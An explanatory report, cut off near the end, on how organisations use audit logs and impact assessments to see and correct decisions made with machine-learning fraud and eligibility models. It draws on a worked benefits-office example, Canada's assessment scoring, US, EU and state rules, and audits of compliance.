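# Impact reviews and audit logs: how organisations see and correct AI decisions

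## What it means for an organisation to see how an AI decision was made

Public bodies and companies use software to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a benefit, a loan, a visa or a job interview. Much of this software uses machine learning, so it applies a scoring method that a model derived from past cases, not a rule that someone wrote down. The organisation is still responsible for every decision, so it needs records that help it find out how a decision was made and correct it if it was wrong. Two kinds of record do this. An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a system and its users did, which the organisation keeps so that others can check it later. An impact assessment is a structured written examination of whom an AI system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. An impact review repeats that examination after deployment, at a set interval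 or after a set event.

An audit log records individual decisions, and an impact review examines their combined effect. The case for either depends on the expectation that an organisation will make better decisions if it can see how its decisions were made.

### One flagged application

A hypothetical benefits office pays emergency advances. It receives about 2,000 applications a week and buys its fraud model from a software company. The company is the model's provider, and the office is its deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work. The model takes in twelve facts about each application and returns a score between 0 and 1. The office pays automatically when the score is 0.70 or lower. A caseworker investigates higher-scoring applications for possible fraud, then pays or refuses.

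One applicant scores 0.74. One of the twelve facts is the number of times she changed address in the past year. Her record lists two moves, but she moved only once. The housing register and the office's file spell her old street differently, and the import counted one move as two. With the correct count, she would have scored 0.61 and received her money the same day.

The caseworker has perhaps twenty minutes for the file. She needs to know that a model sent it to her, which facts the model used and where they came from, and how often cases flagged this way turn out to be fraud. She also needs to know whether she may pay on her own authority, but she has little use for details of the model's architecture.

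Her team manager needs to know whether the same thing is happening to other caseworkers. If eleven of this week's flags involve a double-counted move, the fault is in the import, and caseworkers can't fix it by being more careful. To notice that, the manager has to see flags, outcomes and overrides (cases where a staff member reversed or replaced the system's output) side by side.

The internal auditor reviews the decision seven months later. By then the provider has updated the model twice and someone has changed the threshold to 0.65. The auditor has to establish which model version, threshold and data were used at the time and who made the decision, and needs some assurance that nobody has edited the log entries since.

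The director will probably never open this file, but has to know how often the model flags honest applicants, which groups those applicants belong to, how long they wait for their money, and who can switch the model off.

### Legible decisions, and three things that resemble them

A decision is legible when the responsible staff can find, understand and question its inputs, the rule or model behind it, its output and the human steps around it. The political scientist James C. Scott earlier used the word in a nearly opposite sense, calling a society legible when the state that governs it can read it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses "scrutability" for the reverse, meaning how far outsiders can understand what government does. He divides it into understanding the reasons and evidence behind a decision and identifying the official or institution responsible for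 it. The distinction also matters inside an office, where a caseworker may understand the 0.70 threshold but not know who set it or whom to ask about changing it.

An explainable model lets an organisation see only part of how a decision was made. The city of Amsterdam built a welfare-fraud model that lets people follow how each fact contributes to the score. It used 15 facts and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the documentation and tested the results. Its report, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, describes several difficulties that lie outside the model. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's existing process flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

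In a first test, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than citizens. The city reweighted the training data to correct this and ran a live pilot from June to August 2023. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-nationals, and women 22 percent more often than men. The city shelved the project that November. Anyone could read the model, but part of the record of how the city had made it was gone. When the city later re-ran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its split between training and test data.

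A published disclosure can go out of date or leave out information that staff would need. The City of Amsterdam stated in its entry in the Dutch algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The statement was based on an analysis that predated the pilot's results.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a disclosure of December 2025, explains the model's purpose and its place in the process, but withholds its version, architecture and datasets under freedom-of-information law. It also states that employees who review referrals are not given a risk rating or told that a model made the referral. DWP mixes high-risk cases with a control group and presents this as a safeguard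 against human bias. Employees judge both groups without knowing which is which, which helps DWP compare the results. DWP estimates that the model is about three times as effective as random selection. But employees who do not know that a model was involved cannot question what it did, even though DWP has disclosed its use to the public.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against predefined standards, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. An auditor with legal powers, specialist skills and a month to work can evaluate a system whose logs no caseworker can open. Legibility is a different requirement, because the records must make sense to the people who can still change the decision, and they have less time and usually less training than an auditor.

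### What a log can show, and what stays inside the model

For the woman with the double-counted move, a good log would contain the twelve values that the model received, the model's version, the score, the threshold in force, and what the caseworker then opened, wrote and decided. With this log, anyone who compared the 2 in the address field with the applicant's account would find the error, even if they knew nothing about machine learning.

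The log would not show why those twelve values produced 0.74. In a model like Amsterdam's, a person can read off each fact's contribution. In a large neural network, the computation is a very long series of arithmetic steps, none of which corresponds to a reason a human would give, so storing every step would not help an office understand the decision. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) lists this as "intrinsic" opacity, one of six kinds. Record-keeping helps much more with two of the others: intentional opacity, where a firm conceals details for commercial reasons, and unwitting opacity, where nobody thinks to record the organisational side of a decision. Some systems also produce a written explanation of their own output, but logging that explanation does not show whether it matches the computation.

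Cobbe and her colleagues, who take their approach from English administrative law, think the gap matters less than one might expect. A court reviewing an official's decision mostly asks whether the process was proper, for instance whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. Reviewers can assess an automated process in the same way, without understanding the model's workings, by examining which factors the designers chose, which training data they used, what inputs the system received for this decision and what outputs staff relied on. Verma and colleagues, however, count the opacity of complex models among the significant barriers to audit, alongside poor documentation and logging.

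Both positions seem right about different questions. The log can show whether the address count was correct and whether the caseworker had authority to refuse, but no single entry can establish whether the model treats frequent moves as a stand-in for being foreign. The office can partly test this without examining the model's internals, either by rerunning the case with a 1 in the address field, which lowers the score to 0.61, or by comparing flag rates across groups.

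DWP compared outcomes between groups for its own model in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. The assessment found that the model was more likely to refer requests from non-UK nationals than from UK nationals, but that human decision-makers rejected referred requests from both groups at equivalent rates. No individual case file would show this pattern. DWP judged that concerns about unfair treatment were minimal, kept the model running and committed to retraining it.

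A year later the Independent Monitoring Authority, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked at the same model. IMA (2026) reports that DWP shared classified information, partly during a site visit, which assured the authority that nationality or anything similar is not a risk factor in the model. The two findings are compatible, because a model that never receives a person's nationality can still flag foreigners more often through other facts that tend to go with it. Neither referral rates nor a list of inputs shows which facts those are.

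Interpretability research, which tries to describe a model's internal computation in terms people can follow, would help here. It becomes more useful as inputs become more complex. An office can learn a good deal by changing one field at a time when the input has only twelve, but a forty-page file of letters and medical notes has too many possible variations to try, so outside testing leaves more unexplained.

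### Who answers to whom

An organisation can understand how a decision was made without anyone having to answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum may question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior, or a body, such as a court, parliament or audit office.

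Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, many of whom cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. He also distinguishes transparency from accountability, because publishing a document does not ensure that any particular forum will scrutinise it.

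In the benefits office, the caseworker answers to her manager, the director to whoever oversees the office, and the provider to the office as far as the contract allows. Bovens defines the actor as a person or an organisation, so the model cannot be one. If the caseworker can say only that the system flagged the case, whoever chose the threshold must still explain that choice.

Real forums differ considerably in strength. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), sent to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in July of that year, concerned the effectiveness of the advances model. In it, the department's most senior official was answering to a body entitled to ask for more. A Swedish case shows how a forum's intervention can lead to consequences. Sweden's social insurance agency suspended a model that picked people for benefit-fraud investigation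 after the national data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. Journalists had published their findings about the model in November 2024, seven months before the authority became involved in June 2025.

### Records from a system and records about it

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), which also surveyed 100 practitioners on record-keeping, distinguishes two kinds of records needed to answer a forum's questions. Records from a system describe how it actually ran, including its inputs, its results and what users did on screen. Records about a system describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and include contracts, test results, risk assessments and training manuals. Some recording is passive, as when software writes an entry for each score, while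 active recording requires a person to type in what a machine could not capture, such as the reason for refusing a payment.

An audit log consists mostly of records the system produces. An impact review is a record about the system, and a good one draws heavily on the log. The office needs both because they can disagree. For example, its manual may require caseworkers to read the whole file before refusing, while the log shows that files were open for forty seconds. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens because practice tends to drift from the written procedure.

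Their framework, called reviewability, includes both kinds of record throughout the life of a system. It has four stages, each with its own steps. The right-hand column below applies them to the benefits office.

| Stage | Steps | Records the benefits office would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why the office wanted a model and what it replaced; the assessment, who carried it out and what changed as a result; the contract, including any right to audit the provider |
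| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the past cases came from and who labelled them; why someone chose address changes as a sign of fraud; error rates, and the definition of fairness behind them |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff manuals and data imports; inputs, version, score and the caseworker's decision for each case; the letter to the applicant, the delay and any correction |
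| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who audited the system, why, what they found and what the office fixed; what the office released, to whom and when |

Earlier accounts of the machine-learning process concentrated on the middle stages in this table. Cobbe and colleagues added commissioning and investigation, where managers make most of the choices. The applicant's wrong score shows why it helps to look at several stages. The error is visible in the records of use, but it came in through the data import, and it could do harm only because someone had decided during model building that moving house was suspicious.

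Under the framework, the information provided at every step should meet four criteria. It should be relevant to the relationship between actor and forum, so that the caseworker gets the applicant's data and the director gets error rates. It should be accurate, which for Cobbe and colleagues means correct, complete and representative. It should also be proportionate, with no more detail than the forum is likely to need, and comprehensible to the people who will read it.

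The tests of accuracy and proportionality conflict. An office that records everything spends more on storage, accumulates sensitive facts about applicants, and overwhelms its auditor with entries. But a partial record can put the blame in the wrong place. If the office logged only what caseworkers did, every wrong refusal would look like a caseworker's mistake. Cobbe and colleagues leave the balance to be settled case by case.

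The framework is an argument from legal practice, and Cobbe and colleagues call for further research on how to implement it. It also inherits a limitation from administrative law, where courts are generally concerned with whether the process was correct and much less with whether the outcome was. An office with a poor model could therefore pass this kind of review if its paperwork was faultless. Cobbe and colleagues accept that transparency has limited effect without separate mechanisms of control.

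### The argument for reviews and logs

Put together, the case for keeping these records has four premises:

1. The record holds what is needed to judge the decision.
2. The record is true and complete.
3. The right staff can get the record and understand it in time.
4. Those staff can act on it, and their acting improves decisions.

Reviews and logs lead to better decisions if all four hold. Any one of them can fail on its own, and the flagged application can go wrong in each of these ways.

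Suppose the office logs scores and dates but no input values. Every entry is true and the caseworker can open them all, but nobody will find the 2 in the address field. Or suppose the software logs "caseworker reviewed full file" whenever she presses a button, whether or not she has read the file. The auditor then has a complete-looking record of a review that may never have happened. In another office the input values are recorded correctly but stored on the provider's servers, and the manager's request for them takes three weeks, while the applicant needs the money for this month's rent.

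Action can fail in two ways. The caseworker may see the error but be unable to act on it, because only the provider can correct the field and office rules forbid her to pay while the score stands. Or she may be free to act but override the model mostly when it was right.

The four tests of reviewability relate to the first three premises: relevance concerns content, accuracy concerns truth and completeness, and comprehensibility and proportionality concern whether staff can use what they get. None of them covers action. Bovens's consequences give people a motive to act, but whether people who see more decide better is an empirical question that standards for records cannot settle. DWP, for example, withholds the risk rating from the employee who decides because it is worried about bias. If that worry is justified, a true and readable record on a caseworker's screen can make her decision worse.

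## How an impact review works and when it is repeated

In an impact review of its fraud model, the benefits office looks at months of decisions together and assigns someone to make each change the findings show is needed.

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for public agencies in 2018. It took the idea partly from environmental law, under which a developer may have to study the effects of a road or a dam before building it. AI Now wanted agencies to disclose their systems, assess them, let outside researchers examine them and take comments from the public. Canada has since made a version of the assessment mandatory for federal departments.

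### The steps, in the benefits office

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office, details what US federal agencies must include in an AI impact assessment. Most of the steps below have a counterpart in the memorandum.

The office starts by listing the systems it uses, as US agencies do in an annual inventory. Under the memorandum, no system is too simple to count as AI, but software that only follows rules people wrote doesn't count. The fraud model clearly belongs on the list. The import that copies addresses from the housing register probably doesn't, although it caused the wrong score for the woman who had moved once. The reviewers have to examine the import later, when they check the quality of the model's data.

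They then describe the decision and the people it affects. Suppose the model flags 120 of the week's 2,000 applications and caseworkers find fraud in 30 of them. Before buying the model, the office picked 120 applications at random each week and found fraud in 10. Vought requires agencies to compare the expected benefit with their existing process in this way. On these figures the model is a clear improvement, because the office catches three times as much fraud and delays 90 honest applicants a week instead of 110.

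To identify harms, the reviewers ask who those 90 people are and what happens to them. Suppose each waits nine extra days for the money. Half of them moved house in the past year, compared with a tenth of all applicants. This means 22.5 percent of the people who moved are delayed unnecessarily, compared with 2.5 percent of everyone else. Under random selection, the figure was about 5.5 percent for both groups. The model has reduced the total harm but concentrated it on people who moved recently, and a reviewer who looked only at the totals would have reported an improvement.

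Next the reviewers rate the harms. The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (consolidated text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The reviewers can estimate probability fairly well from the counts above, but they have to judge severity. Nine days without an advance may be a nuisance to someone with savings, but may cause someone else to lose her flat. Because the office can make a late payment but can't undo an eviction, the reviewers should rate eviction higher, even if it is rare.

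Each measure should then address a particular harm. The office might correct the import, show caseworkers the twelve values behind a score, and make a part-payment on the third day of any investigation. A measure such as "Staff will take care" addresses none of the harms above. The office also names an owner and a date for each measure, so that the next reviewers know whom to ask.

Somebody must then decide whether to keep using the model. Under the American memorandum, a reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing the system looks for concerns and gaps. The agency must show the reviewer's comments to the official who signs to accept the risk, which makes it hard for that official to claim later that nobody had raised the problem. In the benefits office, this official would be the director, who can keep the model as it is, keep it with conditions or switch it off.

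US agencies must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, with two exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency publishes a summary. Pilots of "limited scale and duration" are also exempt, though what counts as limited is largely left to the judgment of the officer who certifies them.

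The last step is to set the date of the next review and the events that would bring it forward.

### Data protection assessments, bias audits and model evaluations

Organisations often already have similar documents, such as data protection impact assessments, and may reasonably ask why they need an impact review as well. A data protection impact assessment examines the risks of handling personal data. In the benefits office, the assessor would check whether the model needs a year of address history, who can see it and whether the copy is accurate. If she were careful, she might well find the double-counted move. She would have less reason to ask whether caseworkers have time to read the file, or how nine days without money would affect a family.

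A bias audit compares outcomes between groups, usually groups that discrimination law protects. People who frequently move house are not such a group. An auditor would notice their 22.5 percent only if they tended to be, for example, foreign or young, and if the office had the data to show it.

A model evaluation measures how well a model performs its task on test cases. An evaluator could truthfully report that a quarter of flagged applications are fraudulent, three times the rate found in random checks, and recommend the model on that basis.

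An impact review should draw on all of these. The reviewers add how the office uses the output, how it affects applicants, and a decision by someone with authority. US agencies have a separate duty to test a system before deployment, and their impact assessment should refer to any relevant privacy assessment. In the Canadian questionnaire, departments likewise state whether they have completed a privacy assessment. Reusing this material saves work, but an organisation that only relabels its privacy assessment as an impact review has reviewed only how it handles data.

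### Scoring the model on Canada's scale

Canada calculates the rating from a questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Departments answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department does to manage the risk. Each answer carries points, which add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 for the risk questions and a separate score of at most 77 for the mitigation questions.

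The maxima in the table are the tool's current ones, dated May 2026. The benefits office's scores are invented.

| Area | Questions | Maximum | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **95** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 4 |
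| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 54 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **58** |

Next, if the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of its maximum, the department takes 15 percent off the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands. Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so the office needs 62 points but has 58. Its current score therefore stays at 95, which is 56 percent of 169, and that percentage sets the impact level.

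| Level | Impact | Score | Points out of 169, roughly | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | 0–42 | None |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | 43–84 | At least one expert |
| III | High | 51–75% | 85–126 | At least one expert |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | 127–169 | Required |

The office is at Level III. The peer review column follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which requires review from Level II upwards. Human involvement in decisions also increases with the level. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers before development begins, test and monitor outcomes, and give people a way to challenge decisions.

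Level I systems have fewer requirements than those at higher levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a Level I machine-learning system that helps manage a claims workload record a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, on an older version of the questionnaire. The department did not have to get a peer review, notify clients or carry out Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's method for checking how a policy affects different groups.

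Now suppose the benefits office consults two claimants' groups, improves its audit trail and gains four mitigation points. Its mitigation score reaches 62, so the 15 percent deduction applies and the raw score falls from 95 to 80.75. That is 48 percent, which moves the system down to Level II. The previous four mitigation points would not have changed the raw score, and neither would the fifteen still available. An office with a raw score between 85 and 99 therefore has a strong reason to reach 62 mitigation points and little numerical reason to go further.

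The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate the risk for risk questions. If the provider refuses to describe its training data, and the true answers would have added 12 points, the office's raw score is 83 instead of 95. That is 49 percent of the maximum, which puts the office at Level II because it knows less about its model.

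Data questions carry more points than impact questions, 55 against 52. A system with full marks for both impact and decision, and none elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36 percent, and be rated Level II. No real system would have that profile, but the example shows how much low scores in other areas can offset a severe effect on people.

Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counts Canada's process among several government tools that rely on self-assessment. There are some checks, since departments must be ready to supply supporting documents and they publish the results. The score seems most useful for sorting systems by how much scrutiny they need. It is too sensitive to a few answers to measure harm.

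Comparing scores over time is also unreliable, because the scale has changed. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum raw score of 126 and a maximum mitigation score of 46. On that scale, 95 points would have been 75 percent, at the top of Level III. A department that repeats its assessment should therefore compare its answers rather than the percentages, since a lower percentage may reflect only a new questionnaire.

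### What "regular" means

Most rules on impact assessment require organisations to repeat it, and they set the timing in two ways. With a fixed interval, the organisation repeats the review on a set date even if nothing has changed. With an event trigger, it repeats the review early after an event such as a new model version, a new use, a shift in error or override rates, or a complaint.

Suppose the benefits office signs its review on 12 January 2026 and schedules the next for 12 January 2027. On 9 March the provider installs a new version of the model. On 1 June the housing register changes how it writes street names, and the import starts counting some single moves as two, which wrongly flags eleven more people a week. On 14 September the office lowers its threshold from 0.70 to 0.65.

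If the office relies only on annual reviews, the address fault runs for 32 weeks and delays about 350 people before the next review is due. If it reviews only after a new version or threshold, it does so in March, before the fault exists, and again in September, after the fault has run for 15 weeks and delayed 165 people. Had the office not changed the threshold, it might not have reviewed the system after the fault began, because the fault came from a change in another organisation's database and not from any decision the office made.

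A trigger based on error rates doesn't depend on anyone announcing a change, but it would also struggle in this case. In an ordinary week, caseworkers clear 90 of 120 flagged applicants, or 75 percent. After 1 June, they clear 101 of 131, or 77 percent. With numbers this small, the weekly figure typically varies by about four percentage points through chance alone. An alarm sensitive enough to catch a two-point rise would also give a false alarm in about three out of ten ordinary weeks.

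A complaint could be quicker than any of these. If an applicant wrote on 22 June to say that she had moved only once, the office could find the fault after three weeks. But she would have to know that the office had counted her moves, and someone would have to pass her letter to the person who owns the model. DWP employees who review referrals do not know that a model made them, so they would have little reason to pass the letter on.

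A fixed review date helps catch gradual change. If rents rise and the share of applicants who have recently moved grows by half a percentage point a month, no single month looks unusual. Over a year the share goes from 10 to 16 percent, and a reviewer who compares one January with the next will see the increase.

When a review is repeated depends largely on how the rules define the triggering event. Vought's definition of a "significant modification" includes a change in the conditions or context of use, if it alters the system's impact so much that earlier evaluations become misleading. The housing register's new spelling could qualify. Agencies must also monitor for changes in associated data. The AI Act's term "substantial modification", which matters mainly for providers, is narrower. It covers a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check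 that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A planned update can therefore change who gets flagged without meeting that definition.

Canada lets departments decide how often to repeat a review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews when volumes are high, many clients are affected, the environment changes quickly, or the system is at Level III or IV. The benefits office meets at least three of those conditions. An annual review, with extra reviews in between when a trigger occurs, would be a reasonable minimum for it, and I would be wary of relying on triggers alone.

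### What current rules require

A federal memorandum gave US agencies until April 2026 to document that they follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the memorandum presumes that systems that detect fraudulent use of government services are high-impact. An agency may rebut this presumption in writing, for example by arguing that a flag only sends the case to a caseworker, who then makes the decision. However, human oversight does not by itself take a system out of the category. Agencies must reassess their systems periodically and after significant modifications, but the memorandum does not set an interval for the periodic reassessments.

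The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canadian departments to complete the assessment before a system goes into production. In practice they do it when design begins and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system they built. They then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new and updated assessment when a system is significantly modified. The requirement also covers systems that only support a decision made by an official.

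The European Union has legislated for impact reviews, but the duty does not yet apply. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before they first use a high-risk system. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It must notify the supervising authority of the result, and update the assessment if it considers that any of this has changed. The Act sets no fixed date for a repeat, so the benefits office would not have had to review its system again in June, because it did not know that anything had changed.

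These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days beforehand the European Union postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits office that bought its system before December 2027 and made no significant design changes could therefore wait until August 2030 to comply.

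The Omnibus also reduced the work involved in the assessment. Deployers may now cite their data protection assessment or copy parts of it, and the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, must produce a questionnaire template, including through an automated tool. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists these "greater allowances" among the significant reforms.

The EU justified the delay by saying that technical standards and guidance were late and that national authorities were being set up slowly. Civil-society groups do not accept this. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital-rights organisations, says the package rolls back safeguards before they apply. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from a non-profit law centre, predicts that providers will rush non-compliant systems to market before the new date. The grace period for existing systems gives providers a reason to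 do so.

The official justification seems stronger for some duties than for others. A provider can hardly show that its product meets a standard that hasn't been written, but a public body doesn't need a standard to list the people its system affects and the harms they might suffer. It does, however, need an authority to notify.

Organisations that no such law covers can voluntarily follow ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025. It gives guidance on when to assess an AI system's effects on people and society and how to document the result.

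Colorado has dropped its requirement for impact assessments. Its 2024 AI law called for annual ones, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Critics objected that the law's obligations would stifle innovation, and the state replaced it in May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to tell consumers when they use automated technology in a consequential decision and to explain adverse outcomes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Consumers may also ask companies to correct inaccurate data and provide meaningful human review.

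Those rights would help the woman whose move was counted twice, if a company covered by the law had handled her application. She could have the 2 changed to a 1 and the decision reconsidered. But the law no longer requires anyone to look for the other ten people with the same error that week, so each of them would have to discover it alone.

California has kept the assessment for businesses. Regulations the state approved in September 2025 require a business to assess the risks before it starts processing personal information in a way that presents significant risk to consumers' privacy (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). The business must hand the full report to the state's privacy agency or attorney general on demand. It must also record the names and positions of the people who reviewed or approved the report, according to the law firm Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking,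 Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. The duty has applied to new processing since 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that began earlier.

California's rules require a business to repeat the assessment at least every three years, and to update it within 45 calendar days of a material change that could create new or greater harm to privacy, the National Law Review reports. The business must keep every version for five years or for as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer.

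If the 45-day period applied to the benefits office, it would run from 14 September 2026, when the threshold changed, to 29 October, provided the office accepted that the change was material. If the office did not accept this, the next review would be due in January 2029, by which time the address fault would have delayed about 1,500 people.

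## What impact reviews have found and changed

Even when the law sets a deadline for an impact review, organisations may not carry it out, find anything or act on the findings. Most of the evidence so far comes from government audits, one city's hiring law and a few detailed cases, because the European Union has postponed its own requirement.

### Whether organisations carry out reviews

The Netherlands Court of Audit, in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. For more than half of these, they said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. They had entered only 5 percent in the national algorithm register. For 35 percent of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was performing as expected, in some cases because nobody had set a goal beforehand.

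These figures are less alarming than they look, because 167 of the 433 systems were still experiments and about two-thirds mainly served internal purposes, such as turning speech into text, where a missing assessment may do little harm. But an organisation that skips an assessment because a system seems harmless is assuming what the assessment would find. The organisations themselves had classified most of their systems as minimal risk, and the Court of Audit concluded that they have an incentive to classify low. Van Noordt (2024), in slides about the audit, quotes a respondent who had put simpler systems in the lowest class for the time being and expected to move some of them after "the actual classification".

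The Court of Audit expected the EU's AI Act to reduce some of these risks, but the postponement leaves Dutch public bodies under less pressure to catch up.

Some organisations had not checked even their fraud-scoring systems for bias. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

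New York State's comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, found a more basic gap in 2025: the state had no inventory of its AI systems. According to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025), auditors visited four state agencies, including those responsible for prisons and motor vehicles, and found staff unsure whether tools they already used counted as AI. New York City publishes a yearly list but relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman replied that the list published in March 2026 was the longest yet.

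New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. Each year they must have an independent auditor compare outcomes by sex and race, in a bias audit that covers less than an impact review. They must also notify candidates that they use the tool and post a summary of the audit online, which lets outsiders count how often private employers carry out the required check.

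For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, searching as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

The other employers have not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes them, so the law may require an audit from one firm but not from another that uses the same product. An employer that has posted nothing may have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. "Null compliance" is the study's term for this situation, where researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot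 tell how many of the rest are violating the law.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. They could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024, although an employer that still uses a tool needs a new audit each year. Some employers posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

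In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also placed test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 percent never reached the department.

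*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the department's reply. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits, but their figures match DLA Piper's. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of an eleventh. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified.

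The department's first claim is weak, because few complaints would arrive whether employers complied or the hotline sent most complaints elsewhere. Also, the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither the department nor the comptroller checked employers that had posted nothing.

### What reviewers find

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) studied reviews inside a large audio-streaming company that operates in more than 180 countries. They analysed 107 assessments that product teams had completed on their own systems, and drew on eight interviews with engineers, product leaders and the liaison staff who guided teams through the process. Teams answered more than two dozen questions, including what the realistic worst case was, where performance might vary, and whether they had changed anything to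 address potential harms. The company used the assessments, which did not include a full audit of code or outputs, to decide where it needed to look more closely.

The teams identified harms that an outsider would have struggled to guess. One system compiled playlists only for artists with a minimum number of tracks, which left out musicians with small catalogues. Ranking by popularity could keep newer artists from finding listeners and earning a living. Errors could cut off genuine subscribers or block their payments. Users in new markets might get worse recommendations because the company had little data about them, and artists might be grouped with others they had nothing in common with.

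The company had trained its staff to use a distinction that the researcher Kate Crawford drew in 2017. Harms of allocation occur when a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, and harms of representation occur when it stereotypes or demeans a group. The teams' answers did not fit any published framework neatly, but they came closest to Crawford's and to a longer one by Shelby and colleagues, which adds worse service for some groups, damage to relationships and effects on society at large. Staff had learned Crawford's categories before filling in the form, so the match does little to confirm those categories.

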